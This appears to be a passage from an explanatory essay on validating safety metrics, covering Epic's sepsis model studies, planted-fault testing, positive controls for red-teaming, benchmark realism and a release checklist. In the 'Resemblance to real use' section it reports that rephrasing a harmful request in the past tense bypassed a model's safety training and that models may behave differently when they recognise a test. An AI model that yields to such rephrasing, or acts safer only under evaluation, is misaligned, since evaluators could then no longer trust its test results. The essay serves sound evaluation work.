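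Epic released a second version in 2022, and this time external validation supported the developer's performance figures. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 visits at four health systems. The new model's AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic reported, and it beat the original at every site. The AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors had shown any sign of suspecting sepsis. At the setting the researchers used, the model still produced three to seven false alarms for every correct alert. As of August 2025, more than 100 organizations were still using the original model.

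Even a good external result depends on what the evaluators count. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the second version of Epic's sepsis model at three hospitals near Boston and analysed the same stays in two ways. Counting each patient once, by their highest relevant score, gave an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for each true one. Counting every prediction separately gave an AUROC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for each true one. The first method is generous because it ignores false alarms that came too early in patients who later developed sepsis. The second is closer to what a nurse experiences, but its result depends on how far ahead the model is supposed to predict. Epic allows hospitals to adjust the model to their own patients, but these hospitals had not done so, which may also have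 lowered the scores.

The Boston hospitals ran the model silently, so staff did not see its scores. A silent trial lets a hospital validate an alert before anyone relies on it. A chatbot is much harder to test this way, because the harm depends on how people react when they read its replies.

### Past incidents and planted faults

A metric may look sound in every other way and still not change when a system becomes dangerous. The most direct way to test for this is to apply the metric to systems known to be dangerous.

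One way to test a safety metric is to collect past failures of the system and of similar ones, and work out what the metric would have shown before each. A collision rate like Cruise's fails this test for the San Francisco dragging, because it would have been the same whether the cars stopped or drove on after hitting someone. OpenAI did something similar when it ran its new mental health tests on a model it had already replaced. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) describes how an FDA database of medical device incidents revealed failures that depended on patients' race. These findings informed new guidelines on who should be represented in trials before such devices are released.

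Developers can easily design a metric that would have caught a past accident, but this doesn't show that it would catch a new one. A fairer procedure is to design the metric using some of the past incidents and test it on the rest. New products may have too short a history for this.

The other source is deliberate damage. In an afternoon, engineers could disable the rear sensors on a few delivery vans, put dummies in a driveway on a closed track, and see whether the collision figure gets worse. With sensors only at the front, the figure would stay at 1.2 however many dummies the vans knocked over.

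The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that in effect tested chatbot benchmarks. Researchers trained models to sound warm, which made them more error-prone, but the benchmarks did not detect the increase in errors.

Kaur calls a model with a known dangerous ability a "positive control" and uses it to calculate how much evidence a clean result provides. Suppose a team of testers can get harmful replies from 90% of unsafe models but is so strict that it also judges 10% of acceptable models unsafe. The chance of a clean result is then 0.1 for an unsafe model and 0.9 for an acceptable one, a ratio of 1 to 9. A clean result from one such campaign provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%.

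A test's false alarm rate matters as much as its detection rate. If a team condemned 90% of unsafe models but also 85% of acceptable ones, 10% of unsafe models and 15% of acceptable ones would get a clean result, so that result would lower the odds that a model is unsafe by only a third. Developers who report only how often their attacks succeed omit the false alarm rate, which readers need to interpret a clean result. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build models that could serve as positive controls, but almost none report how often their tests catch them.

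Testing with planted faults, like a hazard analysis, covers only faults that someone has thought of. Planted faults may also be cruder than those that arise by accident. By the zero-failure bound, a metric that catches 30 out of 30 planted faults could still miss one in ten natural faults, even if the natural faults were just like the planted ones.

### Resemblance to real use

The remaining check is to compare the test with the conditions in which people will use the system. The reviewer samples real use, or the nearest thing to it, and looks for situations that the test leaves out or includes too rarely.

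Kaur did this for AdvBench and HarmBench, using 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The benchmark prompts scored 0.18 for similarity in wording to one another and 0.057 for similarity in wording to the real queries. A second method, which compares meaning, gave nearly the same figures. The benchmarks therefore cover a narrow range of prompts that differ from everyday queries.

The benchmarks may still be good, because their designers wanted to imitate attackers, who are a small part of everyday traffic. A benchmark could closely resemble real attacks even if it differs greatly from ordinary queries. Nobody can check this at present, because no large public collection of real attacks exists. Kaur considers building such a collection more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

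Bengio, Clare and colleagues call the difference between results in tests and in real use an "evaluation gap". In one medical study they cite, researchers examined more than 300,000 real interactions and found that models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers. In another study, people got around a model's safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so realistic questions are not enough if something else reveals that it is a test.

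Real use also has drawbacks as a standard, because conversations are private, the worst events are rare, and a new product has no past use to sample. A developer can narrow the gap between the test and real use by first releasing the system to a few people and comparing their use with the test, but some of the gap will remain until the system is in general use. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* therefore recommends testing before release, monitoring afterward, and using the results of one to improve the other.

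### A checklist with stopping rules

All these checks are easier to pass if the developer decides afterwards what counts as passing. Kaur recommends that, before seeing any results, developers publish the harms they will test for, the rates they want to detect, how they will choose the test items and how they will decide whether the system passes. The most useful part of such a plan is a list of results that would stop the release. If one occurs, the developer repairs the system or the metric and repeats the test with new items, since the old ones may have guided the repair.

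| Question for the reviewer | Result that stops the release |
|---|---|
| Does every hazard have a metric, or a written reason for having none? | A hazard that could kill has neither |
| Could a clean result move belief far enough, given the cost of a mistake? | There are too few independent trials, or more failures than the plan allows |
| Does the score measure one thing, and does it still separate systems? | Nearly every system passes, or a severe harm exceeds its own limit behind a good average |
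| Have outsiders measured performance on their own data, at the moment when it matters? | Performance at any planned site is below the threshold |
| Does the metric catch past incidents and planted faults without condemning sound systems? | It misses a fault of a kind that has already caused severe harm |
| Do the test conditions include those of real use? | The system will face a common or dangerous condition that nobody has tested |
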